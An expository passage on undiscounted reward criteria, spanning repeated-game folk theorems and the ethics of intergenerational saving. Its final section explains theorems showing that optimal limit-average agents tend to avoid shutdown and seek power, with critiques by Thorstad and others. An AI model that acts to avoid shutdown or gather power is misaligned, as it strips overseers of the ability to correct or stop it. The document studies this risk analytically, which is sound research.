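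A larger loss, like a longer wait, raises the discount factor needed for a later gain to outweigh it. In *Notes for Repeated Games*, Modica (2025) considers a player who can gain G once and then lose e per period forever. The player declines once the discount factor reaches G/(G + e), however large G is. Similarly, a player accepts a single loss of L in return for a later gain of e per period once the discount factor reaches L/(L + e). With e = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.909 for a loss of 1, 0.999 for a loss of 100 and 0.99999 for a loss of 10,000.

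An MDP with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so the threshold cannot keep rising. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes how the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The policy for the highest interval is Blackwell optimal. Settle or Invest with N = 100 has two intervals, which meet at about 0.99905. Allamigeon and colleagues bound the start of the highest interval using the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominators of the transition probabilities.

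### Axioms for ranking without discounting

The criteria could agree on putting gain first simply because people designed them in similar ways. Jonsson examines this by starting from five conditions on a ranking of reward streams:

- Raising the reward on some step, and lowering it on none, makes a stream strictly better.
- Swapping the rewards on two steps leaves a stream equally good.
- If one stream is better than another whenever both are cut off after n steps, for all large enough n, then it is at least as good in full.
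- Putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change their ranking.
- Adding the same stream to both does not change their ranking either.

These conditions imply that a reward sequence with a higher limit average is always better. A reward of a now and nothing later is as good as nothing now and a later, because the two differ only by swapping the rewards. Adding a later reward of b to both shows that a now and b later is as good as nothing now and a + b later. One can therefore move all the reward in a finite stretch onto a single step, so finite stretches rank by their totals.

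Now suppose x has a higher limit average than y. Let z be x with its first reward reduced by 1. The running total of z still eventually exceeds y's and stays ahead, so z is at least as good as y by the cutoff condition. Since x is strictly better than z, it is also strictly better than y.

The argument uses every condition except the one about putting the same reward in front. Anyone who thinks a large enough finite loss should outweigh a tiny permanent gain must reject at least one of the other four. Discounting violates only the swapping condition, because it gives more weight to earlier steps. The limit average violates the first condition, which is the Pareto principle applied to steps.

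The five conditions also constrain how the ranking breaks ties. Jonsson proves that if a stationary policy is at least as good as every other stationary policy under such a ranking, it is also at least as good as all of them under average overtaking. If the ranking also compares every pair of streams from stationary policies and meets a continuity condition, it agrees with average overtaking on all of those streams.

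A different set of conditions gives the same result. It keeps the first and last conditions and adds the compensation principle, which Jonsson and Voorneveld introduced. Under this principle, a single reward equal to the stream's average exactly offsets a delay of one step. The stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … averages 1, so 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, … is equally good.

For a repeating stream a, b, a, b, …, they derive the size of this payment from the other conditions. Suppose a payment of c makes up for a one-step delay. Then two payments of c make up for a two-step delay, so the stream c, c, a, b, a, b, … is as good as the original. The two streams differ only on their first two steps, so 2c must equal a + b, and c is the average of a and b.

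No explicit criterion that satisfies the first two conditions can rank every pair of streams. Jonsson and Voorneveld note that complete rankings of this kind exist, but that proving this requires the axiom of choice, which gives no way to write one down.

Their own criterion takes the lower limit of the difference in discounted value as γ approaches 1. It can rank 2, 0, 2, 0, … against c, 2, 0, 2, … for every c, but it cannot rank some other pairs of streams. They construct a stream whose running total switches between 0 and 1 over longer and longer stretches, so its discounted value keeps moving between 3/4 and 1 as γ approaches 1. The criterion cannot compare this stream with a single reward of 0.9.

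## What finite punishments and rewards do in repeated games

An agent's early behavior can affect its later rewards if other agents remember it and respond. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice in every round and can see what everyone did before. In *Long-term competition*, Aumann and Shapley (1994) analyze such games as models of continuing rivalry between nations.

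The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile because each player can punish a defection by defecting in later rounds.

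A player's minimax payoff is the lowest reward per round that the other players can hold it to when it plays its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1, since a player that always defects gets at least that much.

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. It is subgame perfect if this remains true after every possible history, including those in which a player has departed from its strategy. Subgame perfection therefore excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out.

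### One defection and a few rounds of punishment

Suppose the players cooperate until someone defects, then both defect for a fixed number of rounds and go back to cooperating. A player that defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In each round of punishment it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2.

| Rounds of punishment | Change in the defector's total | Change in its limit average |
|---|---|---|
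| 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −1,998 | 0 |
| Endless | Falls without limit | −2 |

A player that uses the overtaking criterion judges defection by how it changes the total reward. It defects if no punishment follows, is indifferent if one round follows, and strictly prefers to cooperate if two rounds follow. One round is never enough to deter a discounting player, because the loss comes a step later than the gain. Two rounds are enough if γ + γ² > 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.618.

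Neither a single defection nor any finite punishment changes the limit average of a player's rewards, so a player that maximizes this average has a reason to cooperate in a given round only if defecting would bring endless punishment.

Finite punishments can still affect how often such a player defects. If it defects every time the other player returns to cooperation, two rounds of punishment give it the stream 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, …, which averages about 2.33 instead of 3. With only one round of punishment, the stream is 5, 1, 5, 1, …, which still averages 3. But if its defections become rare enough, like the violations at perfect-square steps, its average stays at 3 however long each fixed punishment lasts.

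### Punishments that cost the punisher

In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing is easy because defecting is also the best response to a player who defects. Modica gives a game in which it is harder. Two players, A and B, each get 6 per round under an agreement. If A breaks it, A gets 7 and B gets 1. B can hold A to 0, but only by accepting −1 itself. If B threatens to do this forever, a patient A keeps the agreement. But the threat is not credible if B discounts future rewards, because after a violation B would get −1 per round forever by carrying it out and at least 1 per round by giving it up.

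A single round of punishment would deter an overtaking A, which would gain 1 and then lose 6. Whether B is willing to punish depends on its criterion. If the agreement resumes afterwards, B's limit average is 6 whether it punishes or not, so a limit-average B loses nothing by punishing. An overtaking B would permanently lose 2, since it would get −1 instead of 1 in that round, so B must be threatened too. Suppose that if B fails to punish, A breaks the agreement once more before returning to it. B then gets 1 + 1 over the two rounds if it refuses and −1 + 6 if it punishes, so it punishes. A is willing to carry out this second threat because it gets 7 by doing so.

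The chain of threats can be much longer. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) describes a two-player game in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim. Each player chooses C or D. They get 1 each if both choose C and −1 each if both choose D. If only one chooses D, that player gets −2 and the other gets 0. Choosing D therefore holds the opponent to its minimax payoff of 0, but the punisher gets −2 in each round that the opponent responds with C.

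Suppose a public lottery tells both players to choose C with probability 3/4 and D with probability 1/4, which gives each an average of 0.5. A player told to choose D can gain 1 by choosing C. Holding it to 0 afterwards reduces its payoff by an average of 0.5 per round, so an overtaking player needs three rounds of punishment to be strictly worse off. The punisher gets −2 in each of those rounds and would rather skip them, and deterring it takes a threat to hold it to 0 for 17 rounds. Enforcing those 17 rounds takes a threat of 87, and enforcing the 87 takes a threat of 437. Each threat is roughly five times as long as the one before, but without discounting they can be any length.

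With discounting, the chain of punishments eventually becomes unenforceable. At γ = 0.99, the first three punishments have to last 3, 18 and 187 rounds. Carrying out the 187-round punishment is worth about −162 to the punishing player, including the return to normal play. Refusing is worth at least 1, even if the opponent then holds the player to 0 forever, so no threat can make the player comply. With a higher discount factor, the same failure happens later in the chain.

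A different strategy avoids the chain by having both players choose D for one round after any violation and restart the punishment if either refuses. In this example, it works for any discount factor above 2/3. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that this kind of mutual punishment, with a suitable length, works in every two-player game if the players are patient enough.

### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

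The general result is a "folk theorem", so called because game theorists knew the original version before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin credit the version without discounting to Aumann and Shapley and to Ariel Rubinstein, whose treatment of overtaking appeared as *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion* (1979). If players can reach a set of payoffs by mixing the outcomes of a single round, and those payoffs give every player more than its minimax payoff, then some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player exactly that expected payoff per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, such equilibria include full cooperation and lopsided arrangements in which one player averages just over 1 and the other more than 4.

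The proof uses a chain of threats. If a player deviates, the others hold it to its minimax payoff just long enough to cancel its gain. Any player who fails to take part in the punishment is punished in the same way, and so on.

In a footnote, Fudenberg and Maskin say that the average criterion supports more outcomes than overtaking because a player who strictly prefers to deviate "must gain in infinitely many periods". The extra outcomes are those that leave a player with exactly its minimax payoff. For example, suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates while the other cooperates only in every third round. The first player gets 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, …, an average of 1. If it starts defecting in a round when the other cooperates, it gets 5 and then at least 1 per round. Its total stays at least 2 higher than if it had kept cooperating, so it deviates under the overtaking criterion.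 If the other player responds by always defecting, the first player's average is still 1, so it has no reason to deviate under the average criterion.

The two criteria also differ when groups of players can deviate together. *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* considers equilibria in which no coalition can gain by deviating. Requiring that threats be worth carrying out does not change the set of payoffs these equilibria can produce under the limit average, but an example shows that it can under overtaking.

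### Why the set of equilibria can jump

The equilibria of very patient players need not approach those of players who do not discount at all. Fudenberg and Maskin give a counterexample with three players, who each choose one of two options. If all three choose the same one, everyone gets 1, and otherwise everyone gets 0. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so without discounting, any average payoff between 0 and 1 can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But for every discount factor below one, the average payoff in such an equilibrium is at least 1/4.

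The proof is short:

1. However the players randomize, at least two of them lean the same way, in the sense that each chooses some option with probability at least 1/2. The third can choose that option too, and everyone then gets at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 on average in that round.
2. Let a be the lowest average that any equilibrium can give. A player who deviates in this way gets at least 1/4 now and at least a afterwards, which is worth (1 − γ)/4 + γa on a per-round scale.
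3. An equilibrium with an average at or near a must be at least as good as deviating, so a ≥ (1 − γ)/4 + γa. Subtracting γa and dividing by 1 − γ gives a ≥ 1/4.

The discount factor cancels, so even a player with γ = 0.999999 cannot be part of an equilibrium that averages 0.1. Under the limit average, this argument fails because the immediate 1/4 has no weight. Under the overtaking criterion, the gain counts, but a longer punishment can always outweigh it. Players can support an average of 0.1 by threatening 11 rounds at 0 after a first violation, 21 if someone disrupts that punishment, 31 if someone disrupts the next, and so on.

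The jump depends on all three players always receiving the same reward. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* call this a knife-edge example, because nobody can punish one player without punishing everyone. Benoît and Krishna (1999), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, explain the higher floor with Quan Wen's concept of the "effective" minimax payoff. Players with equivalent interests are unwilling to hurt each other, so a player's effective minimax payoff must allow for the best response of anyone who shares its interests. Here that raises the minimax payoff from 0 to 1/4. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the jump disappears if the possible payoffs vary in as many independent directions as there are players, because players can then reward each punisher separately.

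Benoît and Krishna also show how the limit average reverses the usual importance of early and late play. They treat a repeated game as a long finite game followed by an "end-game" used for threats. Their method works because the end-game becomes a negligible part of the total as the first part grows. The method cannot handle the limit average, which makes everything before an endless end-game irrelevant.

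### Strategies that work for every high discount factor

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) keeps discounting but does not assume that the players know the exact discount factor. A Blackwell equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium for all discount factors above some threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, the strategies with a two-round punishment form a Blackwell equilibrium with a threshold of about 0.618. Finite punishments can deter deviation here because discounting still gives every round some weight.

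The requirement mainly restricts random choices. A player randomizes only among actions that are equally good for it. If one action gives 1 less now, a later reward has to make up the difference, and a reward in the next round would have to equal 1/γ. No fixed reward equals 1/γ for a whole range of discount factors γ. Cavounidis and colleagues prove in general that a player can randomize only among actions that give it the same reward in the current round.

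When players can see each other's actions, this changes the folk theorem only slightly. Sometimes the other players have to choose at random to hold a player to its minimax payoff, and they can no longer use every random mixture. In one example, the lowest payoff they can impose rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With this adjustment, the theorem still holds if the possible payoffs are varied enough.

The restriction matters more when players see only noisy evidence. If the evidence is public, then in almost all games the players must, in each round, either not randomize or play an equilibrium of the single-round game. If each player instead receives a private signal, and the signals are independent given the actions, then permanent defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. Long-run cooperation therefore depends on how well the players can observe one another, even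 if they are all extremely patient.

### Fines, bribes and threats

A one-time fine or bribe has no influence on a limit-average player, whatever its size. If such a player can gain 0.001 per round forever by breaking an agreement, a single payment of a billion does not persuade it to keep the agreement. An endless payment of 0.002 per round for keeping it does, although it would take 500 billion rounds to add up to a billion. An overtaking player also rejects the single payment, but a one-time fine does deter it from a violation if the gain is also one-time and smaller than the fine.

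The limit-average player, however, loses nothing by its own standard when it carries out its own finite threats. In the game in which punishers lose 2 per round, it can threaten to hold its opponent to 0 for 1,000 rounds. This would lower the punisher's total payoff by 2,500 relative to the normal average of 0.5, but the punisher gives that loss no weight. An opponent with a discount factor of 0.99 would value its own loss at almost 50 and would have reason to make a substantial concession to avoid it. The same threat would have no effect on an opponent that also maximized the limit average.

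The threat is credible only in the sense that the player has no reason to back down. It has no reason to follow through either, since its limit average is the same in both cases. But if backing down would lead other players to exploit the player at a steady rate from then on, its limit average would fall, and it would strictly prefer to carry out the threat.

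## The objection from excessive sacrifice in economics and ethics

In a repeated game, a player can respond to a loss that another player imposes, but generations cannot respond to each other in this way. People alive now can give something up for those who come later, but nobody in the future can give them anything in return. Economists have long asked how much a generation should save for its successors, and without discounting they often conclude that it should save far more than anyone does.

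The argument for extreme saving combines five assumptions:

- Well-being counts equally whenever people enjoy it.
- The future is endless, or very long.
- Investment now can benefit every later generation.
- Large enough gains to some people outweigh losses to others.
- Each generation must do whatever has the best overall result.

Together, these assumptions imply that the present generation should give up almost anything it can invest. If later generations can invest on the same terms, they face the same demand. Economists and philosophers who reject this conclusion disagree about which assumption to drop.

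Arrow (1995) gives a simple version in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*. Every generation receives the same income in goods that spoil, so nobody can save, and only the first generation gets a chance to invest. Suppose its income is 100 and each unit it gives up adds 0.01 to the income of every later generation. Giving up 50 adds 0.5 per generation forever. The loss is finite and the gains add up without limit, so the sacrifice is worthwhile, and giving up 60 is better still. If having no income would be infinitely bad, there is no best choice. Giving up 99 is better than giving up 98, and 99.9 is better than 99, but 100 is worse than any of them.

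Overtaking and the limit average agree in this case, because each further sacrifice permanently raises the well-being of all later generations. Arrow concedes that the opportunity is artificial but argues that a sound ranking should apply to any physically possible choice. He also finds very high saving rates in a more realistic model where every generation can invest.

### How much to save without discounting

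That model goes back to Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), which asked how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones and called discounting them "ethically indefensible". To avoid infinite totals, he assumed a highest level of well-being that a community can reach or approach, which he named Bliss. The best plan is the one with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss over all time. If one plan has a smaller total shortfall than another, its running total of well-being eventually stays ahead, so overtaking also ranks it higher.

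Ramsey derived the following rule:

saving × marginal utility = Bliss − current well-being.

John Maynard Keynes showed Frank Ramsey a short way to explain Ramsey's rule for how much a nation should save. If a nation that saves z pounds a year spends one of them instead, it takes 1/z of a year longer to reach the same wealth, and so reaches Bliss, the highest attainable level of well-being, that much later. At the best rate of saving, the marginal utility of the pound, meaning the extra well-being from spending it, equals the well-being lost through the delay.

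Ramsey illustrates this with a family that has an income of £500 a year. On his scale, spending £200 gives a well-being of 3, spending £300 gives 4, and Bliss is 8. If the family spends £200 and saves £300, it is 5 short of Bliss. Spending another pound would add about 1/60 to its well-being, but would also delay Bliss by 1/300 of a year, a loss of 5/300, which is also 1/60. The family should therefore save £300. If it saved only £200, the last pound it spent would add about 1/300, while saving that pound would add 4/200, or 1/50.

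Ramsey called a saving rate of 60% "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". Maximizing the limit average does not require saving that much, because every plan that eventually reaches Bliss has the same limit average, whether the family saves 60% of its income or 6%.

The rule gives an exact saving rate when investment always earns the same return and each 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by the same percentage, θ. Arrow cites estimates of θ of 1.5 or less. At θ = 1.5, one can write well-being as −1/√C, where C is consumption. This approaches 0 as consumption grows, so Bliss is 0 and the shortfall is 1/√C. Dividing the shortfall by marginal utility, 1/(2C√C), gives saving of 2C, which is two thirds of the nation's income. In general, the nation saves 1/θ of its income, whatever the return on investment.

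Suppose the return is 5% a year and income starts at 100. A nation that saves two thirds of its income consumes 33 at first, and its consumption grows by about 3.3% a year. A nation that saves 20% consumes 80 at first, with consumption growing by 1% a year. The first nation consumes less than the second for more than 37 years, and its total well-being stays behind for about 89 years, then is permanently ahead. Its later generations also save two thirds of their income, however rich they become. Arrow calls a saving rate this high "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

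The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) extends the formula to include discounting. If investment returns r per year and well-being loses weight at a rate δ (delta) per year, the best share to save is (r − δ)/(θr). The following shares assume a return of 5%.

| Discount rate on well-being | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No best share | 67% | 50% |
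| 0.1% | 98% | 65% | 49% |
| 1% | 80% | 53% | 40% |
| 3% | 40% | 27% | 20% |

Three of these figures use values from well-known studies of climate change: 67% for William Cline, 40% for William Nordhaus and 98% for Nicholas Stern. With θ = 1 and no discounting, a higher share always overtakes a lower one. Saving 99% takes almost 2,800 years to overtake saving 98%, but then stays ahead. No share is best, because a nation that saved everything would never consume anything.

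### Judging a criterion by what it recommends

Koopmans (1975) argues in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* that nobody should settle the question of discounting before finding out what each choice implies. In his basic model, extra capital eventually stops raising output. A lower discount rate leads to permanently higher consumption in the distant future, but people have to consume less now and in the near future. He calls it "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" if distant generations miss out on that higher level through discounting because reaching it would require a substantial sacrifice now.

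In that model, a best plan still exists when the discount rate is zero, but small changes to the model can mean that none exists. If the population grows by 3% a year and each person's well-being counts equally, later generations have more weight because they contain more people. Koopmans finds that no best plan then exists unless the discount rate is at least 3%. In an earlier paper, he explains that it is always better to delay the benefits of the initial sacrifice still further. Stopping the calculation after a century does not solve the problem, because the plan then concentrates consumption just before the end and runs down the capital.

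However, the argument that refusing to discount leads to extreme saving depends on investment being productive. Koopmans also considers people who depend on a limited resource that they can neither replace nor fully recycle. Without discounting, everyone who lives before the resource runs out gets an equal share, well above the minimum needed to survive. Discounting gives more to earlier people and uses up the resource sooner, so some later people never live at all.

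Koopmans, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, reports that no utility function for all possible consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also meet certain other reasonable conditions. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, distinguish this logical argument for discounting from the moral argument that, without discounting, earlier generations would have to sacrifice too much. Overtaking avoids the logical problem by leaving some streams unranked, and the limit average avoids it by violating the Pareto principle, but neither removes the moral objection.

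### Which assumption to give up

Arrow gives up equal weight for all generations, though he sees a strong case for it. A moral rule should not favor people merely because of who they are, and being born later does not seem to make anyone less important. But his intuition is that nobody may demand as much saving from any generation as equal weight would require. He tentatively proposes discounting well-being by about 1% a year.

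A discount rate of 1% does little to solve the problem. In the example with a 5% return and θ = 1.5, it lowers the best saving rate only from 67% to 53%. Lowering the saving rate to 20% would require a discount rate of 3.5%, at which well-being a century from now would count for about 3% as much as well-being today.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, gives all generations equal weight but rejects the idea that society should maximize total utility, because this may impose heavy sacrifices on poorer generations for the benefit of much richer ones. Balancing some people's losses against other people's gains seems to him even less justified between generations than among contemporaries. Discounting may produce more plausible saving rates, but he thinks it only softens the effects of a mistaken principle.

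Rawls instead asks what saving rule people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to. He expects them to choose low rates for poor societies and higher rates for richer ones. Once a society has secured just institutions and basic liberties, justice no longer requires any net saving. This limits what each generation owes, whereas under the formula 1/θ, rich and poor generations must save the same share of income forever. He admits he cannot say exactly what the rates should be.

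Brian Barry's *Theories of justice* (1989) questions the objection because calling a sacrifice excessive assumes a standard for what people owe. Anyone with such a standard can point out that the criterion conflicts with it, so the word "sacrifice" adds nothing. Rawls offers such a standard, while Arrow relies more directly on intuition.

The philosopher Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a limit on required sacrifice is not a reason to discount. The belief that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors concerns the burden on the people who must act. It does not imply that benefits matter less because they come later.

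The two views lead to different choices when the cost is fixed. Suppose a government can prevent either 1,000 deaths in 10 years or a million deaths in 1,000 years, at the same cost. Preventing the larger disaster requires no extra sacrifice, so a limit on sacrifice gives no reason to prevent the smaller one instead. But with a discount rate of 1% a year, the earlier deaths count as about 905 and the later ones as about 48. A discount rate also does not guarantee a limit on sacrifice. At 1%, a permanent gain counts for about 100 times its yearly amount, so a large enough gain can still justify giving up almost everything.

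### Richer descendants and the risk of extinction

Diminishing marginal utility limits the sacrifice in Ramsey's model because later generations are so rich that more money hardly improves their lives. Along the best path, marginal utility falls each year by a percentage equal to the interest rate. A pound saved grows, but each pound adds correspondingly less utility when someone spends it. This is why, when θ = 1.5, plans that save more overtake plans that save less only up to a saving rate of two thirds.

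This reply fails when each generation's gain does not shrink. In Arrow's example of a single investment, later generations do not keep getting richer, so each gains the same amount of well-being and the total grows without limit. Diminishing marginal utility also does not limit sacrifice under the limit average. At θ = 1.5, well-being approaches the same ceiling at every constant saving rate above 0 and below 100%, so saving 99.9% ranks as high as saving 67%.

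The risk of extinction gives a different reason to put less weight on the future. Chichilnisky and colleagues weight each generation's well-being by the probability that humanity survives long enough for that generation to exist. Everyone who actually lives counts equally. Mogensen (2019) notes in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* that Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 years and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

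Under overtaking, a permanent gain is then worth about 1,000 times its yearly amount, so a loss larger than that outweighs it. This sets a definite but very high limit on sacrifice. In the saving example with θ = 1.5, it lowers the best saving rate only from 67% to 65%.

The limit also depends on the risk staying high enough. Chichilnisky and colleagues show that the limit holds only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, this condition fails if the population grows by 1% a year forever. It also fails if the risk falls so quickly that humanity has some chance of surviving forever.

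They also assume that people's choices have a negligible effect on the background risk. If people could halve it to 0.05% a year, humanity's expected future would double from about 1,000 years to about 2,000, and that gain could justify a large sacrifice.

Accounting for extinction risk does not fix the limit average. If extinction is certain to come eventually and reward is zero afterwards, every plan has a limit average of zero, so all plans tie. If humanity has a 1% chance of surviving forever, the expected limit average depends only on what happens in that case, so the well-being of everyone in the other 99% of cases does not affect how plans are ranked.

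### Sacrificing one's own reward or someone else's

Arrow's second argument for discounting is that people have obligations to themselves as well as to others. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he suggests that a generation may give its own well-being more weight than that of its successors, while treating all later generations alike. Each generation controls only its own saving, and the next may consume what it inherits. Their separate choices produce an outcome much like constant discounting, even though no generation discounts at a constant rate.

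Mogensen defends a related view based on kinship. Someone who cares more about a spouse than about strangers need not think that strangers have a lower moral status. Similarly, people might care less about more distant descendants without denying their equal moral status. Parfit objected that family ties cannot justify discounting grave harms, but Mogensen argues that special relationships do affect the morality of causing harm.

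Extra weight on one's own interests cannot by itself limit the sacrifice if the gains never end. Suppose a generation counts its own losses 1,000 times as heavily as other people's. A loss of 100 then counts as 100,000, but a lasting gain of 0.1 per generation makes up for it after a million generations. The overtaking criterion therefore still favors the sacrifice. Under the limit average, the loss has zero weight, so multiplying it by 1,000 makes no difference.

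A fixed limit, such as a rule that no generation has to give up more than a fifth of its income, prevents both criteria from requiring excessive sacrifice. The criteria still rank the options the same way, but people do not always have to choose the highest-ranked one. A generation may still give up more if it wants to.

Such permissions protect people who decide about their own sacrifices. If someone works hard for years so that they can live comfortably later, the same person bears the loss and receives the gain. The plan may be unwise, but it takes nothing from anyone else. Rawls agrees that a rational person should care equally about all parts of their life, but he does not extend this reasoning to society, where some people bear the losses and others receive the gains.

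A government that makes poor people poorer today to enrich their descendants imposes the loss on others. Its officials may give up very little themselves, so a right to refuse one's own sacrifice does not protect the poor, who need a constraint on what others may impose on them. Rawls provides one by defining fair saving from the standpoint of the least advantaged people in each generation. Neither overtaking nor the limit average includes such a constraint, because both depend only on the size and timing of gains and losses, not on whose they are.

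## Long-run averages, power-seeking and shutdown

AI agents can also impose losses on people, and the usual safeguard is that their overseers can switch them off. An agent that maximizes its limit average evaluates a shutdown only by the situation it would be in forever afterward.

A recurrent state distribution gives the share of time that an agent spends in each state in the long run. If the agent wanders for a million steps and then stays in one state forever, that state has a share of 1 and every other state has a share of 0. If it ends up alternating between two states, each has a share of 1/2.

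When rewards depend only on the state, the limit average is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the fraction of time the agent spends there in the long run. An agent that settles into spending half its time in a state worth 3 and half in a state worth 1 has a limit average of 2, whatever happened before. A limit-average agent therefore seeks the best recurrent state distribution it can reach and is indifferent among the routes to it.

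In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) use these distributions to study which situations agents tend to end up in. They define a state's power as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there, and measure it by averaging the best results the agent could achieve under many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the agent's expected limit average is 1/2 from a state it can never leave. It is 2/3 from a state where the agent can choose between two places to stay, because that is the expected value of the larger of two random rewards.

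### The power-seeking theorems

The main result, Theorem 6.13, compares two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach, D and D′. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′. One can swap the labels of some pairs of states so that every distribution in D′ becomes a distribution in D.
- The agent's other options do not overlap with D and D′. Any other distribution that is uniquely best for some reward function puts no time in the states that D and D′ use.

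Under these conditions, ending up in D is optimal for at least as many reward functions as ending up in D′, in the following sense. Any reward function yields a set of versions, one for each way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Only D contains a best distribution in at least as many of these versions as only D′ does. If D also contains a distribution that lies outside the copy and is uniquely best for some reward function, the same claim with D and D′ swapped is false.

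The proof pairs up reward functions. Whenever only D′ contains a best distribution, swapping the rewards of the matching states puts a best distribution in D instead. Every reward function that favors D′ therefore has its own partner that favors D.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states. If the agent can reach at least two states where it could stay forever, then for any one of them, most reward functions favor ending up elsewhere. "Most" again allows a tie, but with three or more such states, it is false that most reward functions favor ending up in that one.

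Researchers often model shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave, so the corollary implies that limit-average agents tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position the player dies by going left, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions favor going another way, even though most do not resemble the game's usual score.

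### A fork with one terminal state

Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, one leading to a terminal state and the other to three states, any of which it can stay in forever. Each of the four states has a reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A limit-average agent goes to the state with the highest reward, so it picks the terminal state one time in four.

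Counting reassignments gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, and 6 of them give the terminal state the highest reward. With 999 states on the other branch instead of three, the terminal state would be best once in 1,000 draws on average.

Adding 1,000 unrewarded steps before the three places doesn't change which recurrent state distributions the agent can reach, so a limit-average agent still picks the terminal state one time in four. An overtaking agent does too, because a higher reward forever eventually makes up for 1,000 steps without reward.

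A discounting agent multiplies the best of the three rewards by γ^1,000 before comparing it with the reward in the terminal state. This factor is about 0.000043 when γ = 0.99. The best of three random rewards averages 3/4, so the agent takes the longer branch about once in 31,000 draws.

| Criterion | Chance of choosing the terminal state |
|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | 99.997% |
| Discounting, γ = 0.999 | 72% |
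| Discounting, γ = 0.9999 | 32% |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99999 | 26% |
| Limit average or overtaking | 25% |

The discounting agent's choice is nearly certain because the steps along the way give no reward. If each of the 1,000 steps had its own random reward between 0 and 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 would choose the terminal state only about half the time. The limit-average agent would still choose it one time in four, even if each step gave a reward of −1 million.

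### Limits of the theorems

Theorem 6.13 concerns where agents end up, not which actions they take to get there. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that might idle in the middle of a room even if most reward functions favor ending up elsewhere. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave a terminal state, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid entering one.

Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which the route that gives an agent more power is worse for most reward functions. This is possible because they measure power as an average across reward functions, which a few very high values can raise, whereas "most" depends only on how many reward functions favor a route, not by how much.

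The theorems apply to optimal policies in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Real agents usually see only part of their environment and rarely act optimally, but Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to such agents. They also conjecture that agents with discount factors near one tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers other agents.

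### Trained systems are not random draws

Counting reassignments shows how common a preference is among possible reward functions, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify good ones. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this a central objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He considers someone who could help an old woman across the street or rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person much more likely to harm her.

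Thorstad also questions how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the fork, a Dreamland of ten states would contain the best of the 13 rewards about 77% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now go to Dreamland. The original argument assumes that any reassignment of rewards is a serious possibility. Its defenders would have to abandon that assumption to reply that an intelligent agent would see the Dreamland states as nearly identical and value them alike.

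*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defends a version of the argument for trained agents. It considers an agent in a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it visited during training. If the agent's learned rewards make shutdown optimal there, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown no longer optimal. Both sets of rewards are consistent with the agent's behavior in training.

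Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that rewards consistent with training need not be equally likely. Modern AI systems learn general concepts and apply them in new situations. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) addresses the concern that real agents are not optimal. It extends the results to "retargetable" decision-making procedures, which developers can steer toward different outcomes by changing their settings. The share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. This extension makes the results much more general, but the settings developers choose may still be unusual.

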